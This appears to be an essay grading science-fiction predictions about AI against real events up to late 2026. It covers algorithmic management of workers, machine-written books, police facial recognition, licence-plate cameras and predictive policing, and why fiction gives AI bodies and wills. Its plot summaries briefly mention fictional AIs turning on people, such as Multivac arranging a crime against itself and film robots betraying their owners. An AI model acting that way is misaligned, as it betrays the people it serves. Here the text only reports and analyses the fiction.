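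In February 2026 Burger King said it was testing something similar, an assistant called Patty, in about 500 American restaurants. Patty runs on an OpenAI model and speaks to staff through their headsets. Employees can ask it how to make a sandwich, and it tells managers when a machine breaks down or an ingredient runs out. It also listens for whether staff say "please" and "thank you" to customers, which Burger King describes as coaching. Like Manna, Patty listens to workers, but it mostly answers questions and doesn't dictate each movement, so Brain's claim about headsets was partly right.

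Warehouse monitoring comes closer to the strictness in the novel. In December 2023 the French data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million for monitoring workers too closely. Workers' scanners recorded every interruption longer than ten minutes and flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.

Office workers now get some of the same treatment. Huxiu's account of the Anthropic interviews describes supervisors who use AI-written reports on workload and error rates to ask staff in real time why they have slowed down. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) reports that employees can feel watched where managers push AI hard.

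Law plays no part in Brain's American story until the unemployed need housing. Real legislators acted earlier. A 2024 European Union directive on platform work, such as food delivery through an app, requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a worker or suspend an account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive doesn't cover ordinary employees like Brain's burger staff.

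At the most AI-heavy companies, people supervise the software instead. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. So whether people supervise software or are supervised by it seems to depend a good deal on how much they are paid.

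### The Grammatizator and the authors

Dahl's machine works because Knipe notices that grammar follows almost mathematical rules. Language models learned from examples instead of written rules, but people use them much as they would use Knipe's machine, asking for a genre, a theme and a style and getting a story. In the June index, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the median session for the same job had a single human instruction, so the user had less to do than the operator of Knipe's machine.

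The quality of the stories depends partly on how developers prepare the model. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained creative writers and AI models to imitate well-known authors in short passages. Expert readers preferred the humans' versions when the models worked only from instructions, but preferred the AI versions after the researchers trained a model further on an author's own books, at a median cost of $81 per author. Keeping a plot together for a 300-page novel is harder than writing a short passage, but the further-trained models could imitate a chosen writer well, which was the main part of Knipe's business.

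Dahl's Knipe keeps the only machine and sells its stories to magazines, whereas people who write creatively with Claude mostly produce things that nobody would have paid for. More than 80% of this writing is personal, mostly fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry, and only 13% is for work.

In September 2023, Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new books a day, far more than a novelist could write. It asks authors to declare AI-generated text but doesn't tell buyers, so readers sometimes unknowingly buy machine-written books under human names, as they do in Dahl's story. Nobody knows what share of new fiction these books make up.

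Unlike Knipe, some of his real-life successors didn't pay for the names they used. In August 2023 the American publishing expert Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon that carried her name but that she hadn't written. She thought the text was AI-generated. Amazon at first asked whether she had trademarked her name.

AI companies have wanted authors' existing books for training more than they have wanted their names. A group of writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for training Claude on their work. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was lawful, but that keeping a library of millions of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title to let an AI company train on their books for three years. Both were one-off payments that did not require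 writers to stop writing, whereas Knipe offered an income for life to those who promised to stop.

The closest real parallel to Dahl's contract is in music. In November 2025 Warner Music settled with Suno, an AI song generator company, and they agreed that artists could choose whether their names, voices and likenesses could be used in new AI-made music.

Dahl's writers give in one at a time. In the last lines, the narrator is trying not to sign, with nine hungry children in the next room. None of the writers thinks of joining a union, although American screenwriters already had one when Dahl wrote. That union, the Writers Guild of America, struck for 148 days in 2023, over pay as well as AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, studios can't count AI as a writer, make writers use it, or give them AI-generated text without telling them. Screenwriters could bargain because a few studios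 employ most of them, but novelists work alone, as Dahl's did, and they went to court instead.

### Claims that are still open

Most of the largest claims in these works have no date, and they are hard to judge in late 2026 because AI agents are improving quickly. Anthropic may be an early example of what *Player Piano* describes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that the entry-level share of the company's technical hires has fallen from nearly 30% to 9% since March 2025. The company calls its staff "a thin layer atop a growing contingent of AI agents", which is close to how Vonnegut's engineers see themselves. Outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives, since it sells those agents and was expected to list its shares soon. It is also an AI company with many programmers, so the same change may not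 happen at a hospital or a bus company.

Čapek's Domin, who makes the machines and announces the end of work, now has real counterparts, though they sound less pleased. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Humlum and Vestergaard cite this alongside the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Unemployment would have to more than double from 4.0% by 2030 to reach even Amodei's lower figure.

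*Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030 by Anthropic's own economists, is less alarming. In it, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the normal rate of growth. Only growth faster than any in history seriously damages knowledge workers' wages and job prospects. In that case society would also be much richer, and the question would be who owns the machines, which is also what divides Brain's America from his Australia.

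### The grades

Undated claims that haven't come true count as not yet due.

| Work | Claim | Kind | Grade | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | The same machines do office work and manual labour | Capability | Partial hit | |
| *R.U.R.* | The head of the company that makes them predicts that they will replace workers | Social response | Hit | |
| *R.U.R.* | Goods become almost free and nobody has to work | Social response | Not yet due | |
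| *R.U.R.* | Governments arm the machines against rebelling workers | Social response | Not yet due | |
| *Player Piano* | A machine learns a job from a record of skilled people doing it | Capability | Hit | Already under way |
| *Player Piano* | Machines take skilled manual work first, then clerical work | Date | Partial hit | Already under way |
| *Player Piano* | Only a small class of engineers and managers has real work | Social response | Not yet due | |
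| *Player Piano* | The state gives everyone else make-work | Social response | Not yet due | |
| "Grammatizator" | A machine writes saleable fiction to order, in a chosen style | Capability | Hit | |
| "Grammatizator" | Readers buy it under human names without knowing | Social response | Hit | |
| "Grammatizator" | The machine's owner pays authors for their names and their silence | Social response | Partial hit | |
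| "Grammatizator" | Machines write half of all new fiction in English | Users | Not yet due | |
| *Manna* | Software manages low-paid workers before robots can replace them | Social response | Hit | Already under way |
| *Manna* | It directs fast-food staff step by step through headsets | Form | Partial hit | Already under way |
| *Manna* | Robots that can see then take the jobs, and mass unemployment follows | Social response | Not yet due | |

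## Surveillance: fictional watchers and real monitoring systems

Employers can monitor their staff closely because the staff need the wages. Police forces and technology companies also watch people who don't work for them, and fiction writers have given different explanations for why people would put up with it. George Orwell's characters have no choice. In Isaac Asimov's fiction, people accept surveillance because it has almost abolished war, in Philip K. Dick's because it prevents murder, and in Dave Eggers's because it is convenient and everyone else has joined.

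### Four kinds of watcher

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (Orwell, 1949), Winston Smith, a minor member of the ruling Party, has a telescreen in his flat. It shows programmes and picks up sound and pictures at the same time, and he can turn it down but not off. He doesn't know how often the Thought Police look in. It is "even conceivable that they watched everybody all the time", so he has to behave as if they are watching him.

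Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) brings back Multivac, the giant government computer. Everyone on Earth gives it personal data from the age of 18, and it has begun to predict crimes. Police confine Joseph Manners to his house without telling him what he is expected to do, and the probability of the crime rises. The intended victim is Multivac, which has arranged the crime because it is tired of everyone's troubles and wants to die.

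In Dick's "The Minority Report" (1956), three mutants foresee crimes, and a police division called Precrime arrests the predicted culprits before they act. Then the mutants name its head, John Anderton, as the future murderer of a man he has never heard of. Steven Spielberg's 2002 film moves the story to Washington in 2054 and adds scanners that recognise passers-by from their eyes. The mutants are people, so the part of the story to compare with AI is how the police use the forecasts.

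Eggers's novel *The Circle* (2013) follows Mae Holland, a new employee at a hugely popular internet company. The company sells tiny, cheap cameras that customers can put up anywhere, for anyone to watch. Mae agrees to wear a camera all day, as politicians have begun to do to prove their honesty. Her former boyfriend wants to be left alone, but her viewers hunt him down with drones and he drives off a bridge.

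### Faces in London

British police now use live facial recognition, the real system closest to the scanners in Spielberg's *Minority Report*. A camera on a van or lamp post films a street, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with a list of wanted people. If two faces are similar enough, the software alerts a nearby officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. The force put its false alert rate at 0.0003% of more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That is about ten false alerts. A rate per face will always look tiny because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist, but one false alert for about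 every 96 arrests is still low.

Eight of those ten alerts involved black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, but significance depends on what the imbalance is compared with. If 30% of passers-by were black and the software made mistakes equally often with everyone, the chance of eight or more of ten errors involving black people would be about 1 in 600. A watchlist with many black faces could produce the same pattern without any fault in the software. In 2023 an independent test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the strict setting the police used, but more false alerts for black people at looser ones.

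Live facial recognition scans many people for each arrest. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* puts the 2025 total at more than 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests, or about three arrests per 10,000 faces. Police in Norwich scanned over 7,000 people in November 2026 and matched nobody, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026). At London's rate, they could have expected two arrests.

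The Metropolitan Police also tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, for six months. The cameras scanned 470,000 people and raised one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) attributes 173 arrests to the trial and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused.

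Police also use facial recognition after a crime, comparing a photograph of an unknown suspect with millions of police images, and this use has a worse record. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a Guardian article on an official inspection, which found that some investigators didn't know that a match is a lead and not evidence. The inspectors also found that the software wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often. In tests published in December 2025, the national police database's software, at one setting, returned false matches for 0.04% of white people and 5.5% of black people. The Home Office says police forces can switch from 2027 to a new algorithm, which its tests found to be unbiased.

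### Number plates in America

American police rely more on tracking cars. Roadside cameras from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, record every passing vehicle's number plate, model, colour and bumper stickers. Police can search the records without a warrant (The Texas Tribune, 2026), and thousands of agencies in 49 states can share them (Fortune, 2026). Young Americans for Liberty, a campaign group that opposes the cameras, quotes Flock's figures of more than 120,000 cameras and about 20 billion scans a month.

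Towns bought Flock's cameras to find stolen cars and missing people, but police have also used them for other purposes. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reports more than 4,000 searches that local and state police made for federal agencies or for immigration purposes, although ICE had no contract with Flock. The cameras also misread plates. Capital Analytics Associates' *Flock cameras, public safety and use of AI* mentions an internal review in Roseville, California, that found misread plates in 71% of theft alerts. Police in Arkansas held a couple and their baby at gunpoint after one such error.

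Many people have objected. The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock's surveillance cameras since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). But Flock says it serves more than 6,000 communities, so about one in thirty has left. *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some of those that left have bought similar cameras from a competitor.

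Orwell's forecast of who would be watched was the reverse of what has happened in Britain and the United States. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the police concentrate on Party members, about 15% of the population, and most of the poor don't have a telescreen. British and American police put cameras where they expect to find wanted people. The Metropolitan Police, for example, chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate.

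### Cameras that people buy

Amazon now sells a fairly exact counterpart to the telescreen, the Echo Show. It has a screen, speaker, microphone and camera, and answers questions through the voice assistant Alexa. By early 2025 Amazon had sold about 600 million Alexa devices, most of them without a camera. Owners can unplug them, and the devices are supposed to send recordings to Amazon only after detecting the wake word.

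Eggers understood better than Orwell how monitoring devices would get into homes. Millions of householders put Amazon's Ring video doorbells on their front doors without any law requiring it, because they wanted to see who was there and whether a parcel had come. This was an easy forecast by 2013, when home security cameras were already on sale and more than a billion people used Facebook.

Anyone can watch the footage from Eggers's cameras, but the owner of a Ring camera decides, at least in principle, who sees its footage. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring of letting staff and contractors watch customers' private videos. One employee viewed thousands of recordings of women in bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Police can ask owners for footage. They can also get it without the owner's consent through a warrant or, in some emergencies, directly from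 the company.

Hardly anyone in *The Circle* objects to surveillance for long, but Ring's Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 drew objections. It showed neighbours' cameras working together to find a lost dog, and many viewers realised that the cameras could find a person in the same way. Within days, Ring and Flock cancelled a planned partnership that would have let police using Flock's software ask Ring owners for video.

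### How software forecasts crime

Predictive policing means using data to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it. Dick and Asimov both wrote about the second kind, but American police forces mostly bought the first. The best-known product was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, and it worked roughly like this:

1. The police supply records of past crimes, with the type, place and time of each.
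2. The software divides the city into boxes 500 feet square.
3. For each box, it estimates how many crimes of a given type to expect.
4. It ranks the boxes and marks the highest on a map for the next shift.
5. Officers spend spare time in those boxes, and the crimes they record go into the next forecast.

The third step borrows from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglars behave a little like this, since they often return to a street they know. The expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t* is

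λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μₙ is the box's usual rate and the sum runs over its past crimes, each at a time tᵢ. The number θ is how many further crimes one crime leads to on average, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. Suppose that a box usually has one burglary every 100 days, that θ is 0.2 and that ω is 0.1 per day. The day after a burglary, the expected rate is 0.028 a day, nearly three times the usual 0.01. A month later it is almost back to normal.

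PredPol's founders and colleagues published a test of the method in Los Angeles in 2015. The areas it picked captured between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as those chosen by police analysts, and patrols based on its predictions were associated with a 7.4% fall in crime. In 2023 The Markup, an American news site, checked 23,631 of the company's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a later reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The journalists used only predictions for places police weren't patrolling at the time, so deterrence can't explain the low success rate.

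These two results are compatible. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 670 boxes. Three shifts a day for ten months make about 600,000 combinations of box and shift. If 600 relevant crimes had occurred, a random guess would have been right about once in 1,000 times. The software could therefore have been several times more accurate than chance and still have sent officers to more than 200 places without a relevant crime for every one with a crime. Dick's police receive forecasts that name the offender and the victim, and no commercial product has come close to that.

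Most of the well-known American predictive policing programmes have ended. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year, and PredPol's company, by then renamed Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. In 2019 Chicago stopped scoring people on their risk of being involved in a shooting. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, evaluated an early version of Chicago's list and found that people on it were no less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because detectives used the list to look for suspects.

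This is a milder version of what happens to Joseph Manners, whose arrest makes the crime more likely. Software that predicts where crime will happen has a similar problem, because officers record more crime where they spend more time. In 2016 the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published method on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The method would have targeted black residents about twice as often as white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

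The closest real case to Precrime is in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its app in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for such things as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published that year show that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them, without convictions, to what they called education and training. Unlike the police in Dick's and Asimov's stories, the authorities didn't need accurate forecasts, because they were willing to detain people on weak suspicion.

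Predictive policing is gaining ground again in Britain. Amnesty International found in 2025 that almost three-quarters of the country's police forces had used some form of it. That August the government announced plans for an AI map, due by 2030, showing where crime is likely. In Australia, Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) noted that the City of Sydney has proposed adding AI to its street cameras.

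Asimov's other guess, that people would confide in the computer that reports them, has started to come true, though in a form he didn't expect. Multivac's users confide in it as citizens, while ChatGPT's do so by choice and to a private company. OpenAI said in August 2025 that staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and may tell the police if the danger is imminent. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the company disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier without alerting the police. Critics complained that it had reported too little.

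### Too few watchers

By Orwell's own figures, the Thought Police probably couldn't watch everyone, though he left the possibility open. Oceania has about 300 million people, of whom some 45 million belong to the Party. If one officer could follow ten Party members at once by telescreen, watching the whole Party around the clock in three shifts would take 13.5 million officers. The ruling Inner Party has only six million members. East Germany's secret police, one of the largest ever for the size of its country, had about 91,000 staff and 180,000 informers for 16 million people, and it too had to choose whom to watch.

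Software has removed much of this limit. At three seconds a plate, it would take about 100,000 full-time clerks to write down the number plates Flock scans each month. But until recently, machines could match a face or a plate but couldn't tell what a conversation or a pattern of journeys meant, so a person still had to read the file. Language models can read files, and they were at the centre of a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department.

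The Department of War wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's contracts ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused to drop either exception. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal. That doesn't fully address Amodei's concern, which was about uses the law hasn't yet forbidden. Still, it is fair to ask whether an unelected contractor should overrule its government on what the law should allow.

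President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label 2–1 in a parallel case. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) expects it to agree in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case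 Next?* The judges were deciding whether the government could exclude the company, and the limits of AI surveillance remain a matter for Congress.

None of the four writers imagined a supplier that refuses a customer. Orwell's state makes its own equipment, and Eggers's company is itself the danger. A refusal has limited effect when the customer can buy elsewhere.

Automated surveillance still needs people to check what the software finds. If a program monitors ten million people and wrongly flags one in a thousand each month, someone has to look carefully at the cases of 10,000 innocent people a month. If there are too few checkers, or they trust the software too much, as the British inspectors found some detectives did, the errors lead to arrests. The shortage of watchers in Orwell's novel gave Winston a little protection, but a shortage of checkers puts innocent people in more danger.

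### Legal limits

Winston's diary isn't illegal, because in Oceania "nothing was illegal, since there were no longer any laws". Law barely restrains the watchers in the other three works either. Real governments have been slow to legislate on surveillance, but they have done more than the writers expected.

The European Union has gone furthest. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned several practices outright:

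- forecasting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- collecting face images in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

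The exceptions cover imminent threats to life, terrorist attacks, suspects in listed serious crimes, and searches for missing people and victims. Police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The first ban would rule out Precrime, but forecasts of where crime will happen remain legal. The Act also doesn't apply to national security, so it wouldn't have settled a dispute like Anthropic's.

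Britain is moving towards letting police use live facial recognition under certain conditions. The Metropolitan Police won a court case over the technology in 2026, and the force says the judgment confirms that its use is lawful. In November the Home Office promised a dedicated law that would let police use it only where they believe wanted people might be present. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop forces that break the rules. That month 100 officers in London began testing handheld scanners, which Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, says scan people's faces without their consent.

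In the United States, most limits on surveillance come from town councils that cancel contracts. In 2026, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from selling precise location data, the kind of record Amodei had in mind.

Fiction may deserve some credit for these limits. Time wrote in 1999 that Orwell held the world record for scaring people away from a plausible future, which would make his novel a self-defeating forecast. But the same article observed that security cameras were already everywhere, so his readers evidently didn't object to those. The predictions he got wrong are still counted as misses below.

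### The grades

Orwell's claims are about 1984, but checking them against 2026 and judging the date separately is more informative. Of the other works, only the film of "The Minority Report" gives a date, 2054, so it is too early to count most of their unfulfilled predictions as wrong.

| Work | Claim | Kind | Grade | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | A device in the home plays programmes and can pick up sound and pictures | Form | Hit | |
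| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | The state forces people to have one, and they can't turn it off | Users | Miss | |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | Human officers do the watching | Form | Partial hit | |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | The poor majority mostly go unwatched | Users | Miss | |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | No law limits the watchers | Social response | Miss | |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | All this happens by 1984 | Date | Miss | |
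| "All the Troubles" | People tell a computer their private affairs | Users | Partial hit | |
| "All the Troubles" | Police confine people because of a computer's forecast | Social response | Partial hit | |
| "All the Troubles" | Acting on a forecast makes the crime more likely | Social response | Partial hit | |
| "All the Troubles" | Forecasts almost put an end to murder | Capability | Not yet due | |
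| "The Minority Report" | Forecasts name the future murderer and the victim | Capability | Not yet due | |
| *Minority Report* (film) | Scanners recognise passers-by in public places | Capability | Hit | Already under way |
| *Minority Report* (film) | Washington arrests murderers in advance by 2054 | Date | Not yet due | |
| *The Circle* | People buy the cameras and put them up themselves | Users | Hit | Already under way |
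| *The Circle* | Anyone can watch the pictures | Form | Not yet due | |
| *The Circle* | Politicians wear cameras all day to prove their honesty | Social response | Not yet due | |
| *The Circle* | Public opposition is too weak to matter | Social response | Not yet due | |

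## Why stories about AI err in the same directions

The graded works differ widely in purpose, yet many of their mistakes are alike. Asimov put AI in the body of a robot, Jonze gave it a will of its own, Orwell gave the state all the equipment, and Lang's plot leads to a riot and a flood. Real assistants came as text boxes from several competing companies, and most users carried on much as before. Hermann's point that the needs of drama determine what fictional machines are like explains part of the difference. Prices, regulators and slow changes of habit are also hard to put in a scene, so writers tend to leave them out.

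### A body and a will

A story needs characters, and the simplest way to make a machine into a character is to give it a human body and mind. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which came out of four workshops with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gives three reasons why fictional machines look human. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animal, so they picture other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, as like themselves. Fictional machines usually do a human job, so they look like the person who used to do it. And film and television need bodies to show on screen.

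A count of robots in films shows the same pattern. It covers 134 well-known science-fiction films rated above 5 out of 10 on IMDb. They contain 108 robots, 74 of them humanoid, and 68 of those 74 can deal with people about as well as another person could. Because the count started from robots, it probably exaggerates how often AI on screen has a body, although it includes Samantha from *Her*, who has none.

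Once a writer gives an AI a body, other mistakes about uptake follow. Asimov's Robbie is expensive because somebody had to build him, and the neighbours can turn against him because they can see him. Asimov reasoned quite well about how a town would receive such a machine, but most users pay nothing for a chatbot, and the person at the next desk may not know that anyone is using one.

Giving a fictional AI a mind also leads stories to err. Because Samantha has desires, *Her* can end with her choosing to leave, which no real companion chatbot is in a position to do.

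### Conflict

The Royal Society notes that a perfect world makes a dull story, so writers find it much easier to hold a reader with a disaster. For one of the workshops, Gabriel Recchia analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

Robots in films rebel outright less often than their reputation suggests. In the 134 films, 59 robots work as servants or assistants, and 49 of them stay loyal to their owners. HAL is more famous than most of the loyal ones. But a viewer who took the films as a forecast would expect about one robot servant in six to betray its owner.

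A writer who rules out a robot rebellion has to find conflict elsewhere. Asimov disliked plots in which the creature turns on its maker, so he gave his robots laws that forbid it. The hostility in *I, Robot* therefore comes largely from the public and leads to bans that real governments never passed. Real distrust is harder to dramatise, because people can think chatbots are bad for society and still ask them for medical advice, which creates little conflict.

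*Frankenstein* is the usual model for stories about a struggle between people and their creations. *From Monsters to Mazes* (2024) argues that Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what he is accused of, is a better guide to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. On this view, the technology gives people more choices while reducing their influence over how meaning is made. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a wedding speech can get twenty versions in a minute, but all twenty will reflect the same software's patterns. *The Trial* contains no intelligent machine, so it is not a forecast of AI.

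### A small cast and a single turning point

A novelist can follow perhaps a dozen people closely, whereas a market consists of millions of decisions by strangers. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it cited the percentage of users still choosing the model, which would be hard to dramatize. In Spike Jonze's film *Her*, the AI says goodbye to its user before it leaves.

In the summer of 2020, interviewers asked 25 academics who study AI and its future which stories dominate and which are missing. Several said that designers, programmers and operators are often invisible in science fiction, which leaves a human facing a machine. The missing stories included those about AI in factories, farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where it makes small improvements that customers never see. One academic expected many of these stories to be boring. The Royal Society adds biased decisions, lost privacy and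 fragile digital infrastructure to the missing subjects, and warns that a debate about the future of work goes wrong if it covers only robots directly replacing people. The payroll records support that warning, since young workers lost ground through reduced hiring, which is hard to show on film.

The interviews are weaker evidence than a count of stories, because these academics spend part of their working lives correcting popular ideas about AI and may have listed the stories they would like the public to hear. One also said that human-level AI was a question for science fiction, not a realistic prospect. That claim looks much weaker in late 2026 than the complaint about invisible programmers.

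Plots also tend to center on one clear change. Walton finds in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* that recent stories about AI often have a marked "before" and "after", separated by a technological breakthrough. In *Player Piano* the change happens while the workers are away at war.

Real uptake has been fast but uneven, and no single date marks it. Far more American adults use a language model every week than say that AI heavily influences their routine. To reflect this, a novelist would have to show one person whose life AI had transformed and several neighbours who had used it only for small tasks such as planning a holiday.

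### The machine as the opposite of a person

Writers often use a machine to ask what makes people human, so they leave out of the machine whatever they think the answer is. The machine becomes cold, logical and literal. In Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", the computer means well, but it takes a repairman's joke about his wife literally and gives him a recipe for poison.

A present-day chatbot would probably recognise the joke, and it would refuse to give the recipe in any case. Its typical fault is nearly the opposite of Joe's, because it is fluent and agreeable and sometimes flatters.

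One of the interviewed scientists sorted Hollywood's AI stories into two plots. The first is an uprising, as in *The Terminator*, and the second is the story of Pinocchio, in which a mechanical being such as Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, wants to become human and have feelings. In both, the machine lacks emotion or must earn it. Language models, by contrast, learned the language of sympathy from their training text and could write a tender letter before anyone had settled whether they feel anything.

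Some writers made their machines warm rather than cold, as with Robbie and Samantha. In "Be Right Back", Brooker wrote a scene about a machine that is too agreeable. Martha tells the artificial Ash to leave the room, and when he does, she complains that the real Ash would have argued.

### Japanese and Chinese stories

If these mistakes come from storytelling in general, writers everywhere should make them, and Japanese writers seem to make some of them. British newspapers and websites often illustrate AI with the Terminator, while the best-known intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a plump and friendly robot cat. According to the Royal Society, Japanese fiction more often shows AI as a friend or a tool than as a slave or servant, but it too usually gives AI a body. So the two traditions differ in how hostile they make AI, but both usually give it a body. Friendly robots in comics don't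 seem to have sped up the use of algorithmic management in Japan, where managers use it far less than American or European managers do.

For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers to choose 115 fictional AIs. Of these, 55 came from Japan and 52 from the United States, and 93 first appeared in novels. The researchers scored each AI on features such as human shape, language and network connection, then used a statistical method to sort the AIs into four groups.

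| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like characters | 46 | The robots of *I, Robot* |
| Helpers, often in the form of a vehicle | 26 | HAL |
| Infrastructure, connected to a network | 25 | Skynet in *The Terminator* |
| Simple machines that can't adapt | 18 | A robot mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

The infrastructure group is the closest to today's AI, and every work in it dates from 1970 or later. The earliest is Shinichi Hoshi's "Voice Net", in which an AI on the telephone network makes recommendations much as websites do now. Leinster had written about something similar in 1946, so either the experts missed his story or the method put it in another group.

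Human-like characters make up 40% of this list, which is half Japanese and consists mostly of written works, compared with 69% humanoids in the mostly American and western European films. The experts chose for variety and tried to include only the original of each type, which excludes the many imitations of a famous robot, so the gap doesn't show that novelists or Japanese writers are less likely to give AI a human form. Osawa and colleagues also don't compare Japanese works with American ones.

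Counting AI films by country can also mislead. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) divided each country's AI films by its total film production, and Australia came first with five films. These included two sequels to *The Matrix* and two *Resident Evil* films, which few viewers would call Australian.

Single works are more informative. Satoshi Hase, a co-author of the study, wrote the Japanese novel *Beatless*, in which a networked AI monitors and predicts what people do. It deals with them through Lacia, who looks like a young woman, because that makes people easier to persuade. This gives Hase a character with a body without treating the body as the AI.

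Walton finds that recent science fiction has generally been slow to deal with machine learning, the statistical method behind today's AI, and that some of the most striking exceptions are Chinese. *AI 2041* (2021) combines stories by the novelist Chen Qiufan with essays by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China. In Chen's "The Golden Elephant", a family's insurance premium rises when the daughter grows close to a boy from a lower caste. The AI has no will or body, and the conflict comes from the higher premium. Chen had worked for Google and Baidu, though, so his industry experience may explain this approach better than his nationality does. Walton also thinks that Lee's enthusiastic essays blunt Chen's criticisms.

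### Films, written stories and companies

The 79 claims graded so far allow a rough test of what helps a story forecast accurately. A business drives the plot in "A Logic Named Joe", *R.U.R.*, "The Great Automatic Grammatizator", *Manna*, "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", *The Circle* and "Be Right Back". *Player Piano* is not in this group because a national board of planners runs its economy.

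| Group of claims | Claims | Hits | Flagged hits | Partial hits | Misses | Not yet due or too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From films and television | 21 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| From written works and one play | 58 | 16 | 6 | 15 | 10 | 17 |
| From works where a business drives the plot | 35 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| From other works | 44 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 18 | 6 |
| About form | 13 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
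| About social response | 30 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

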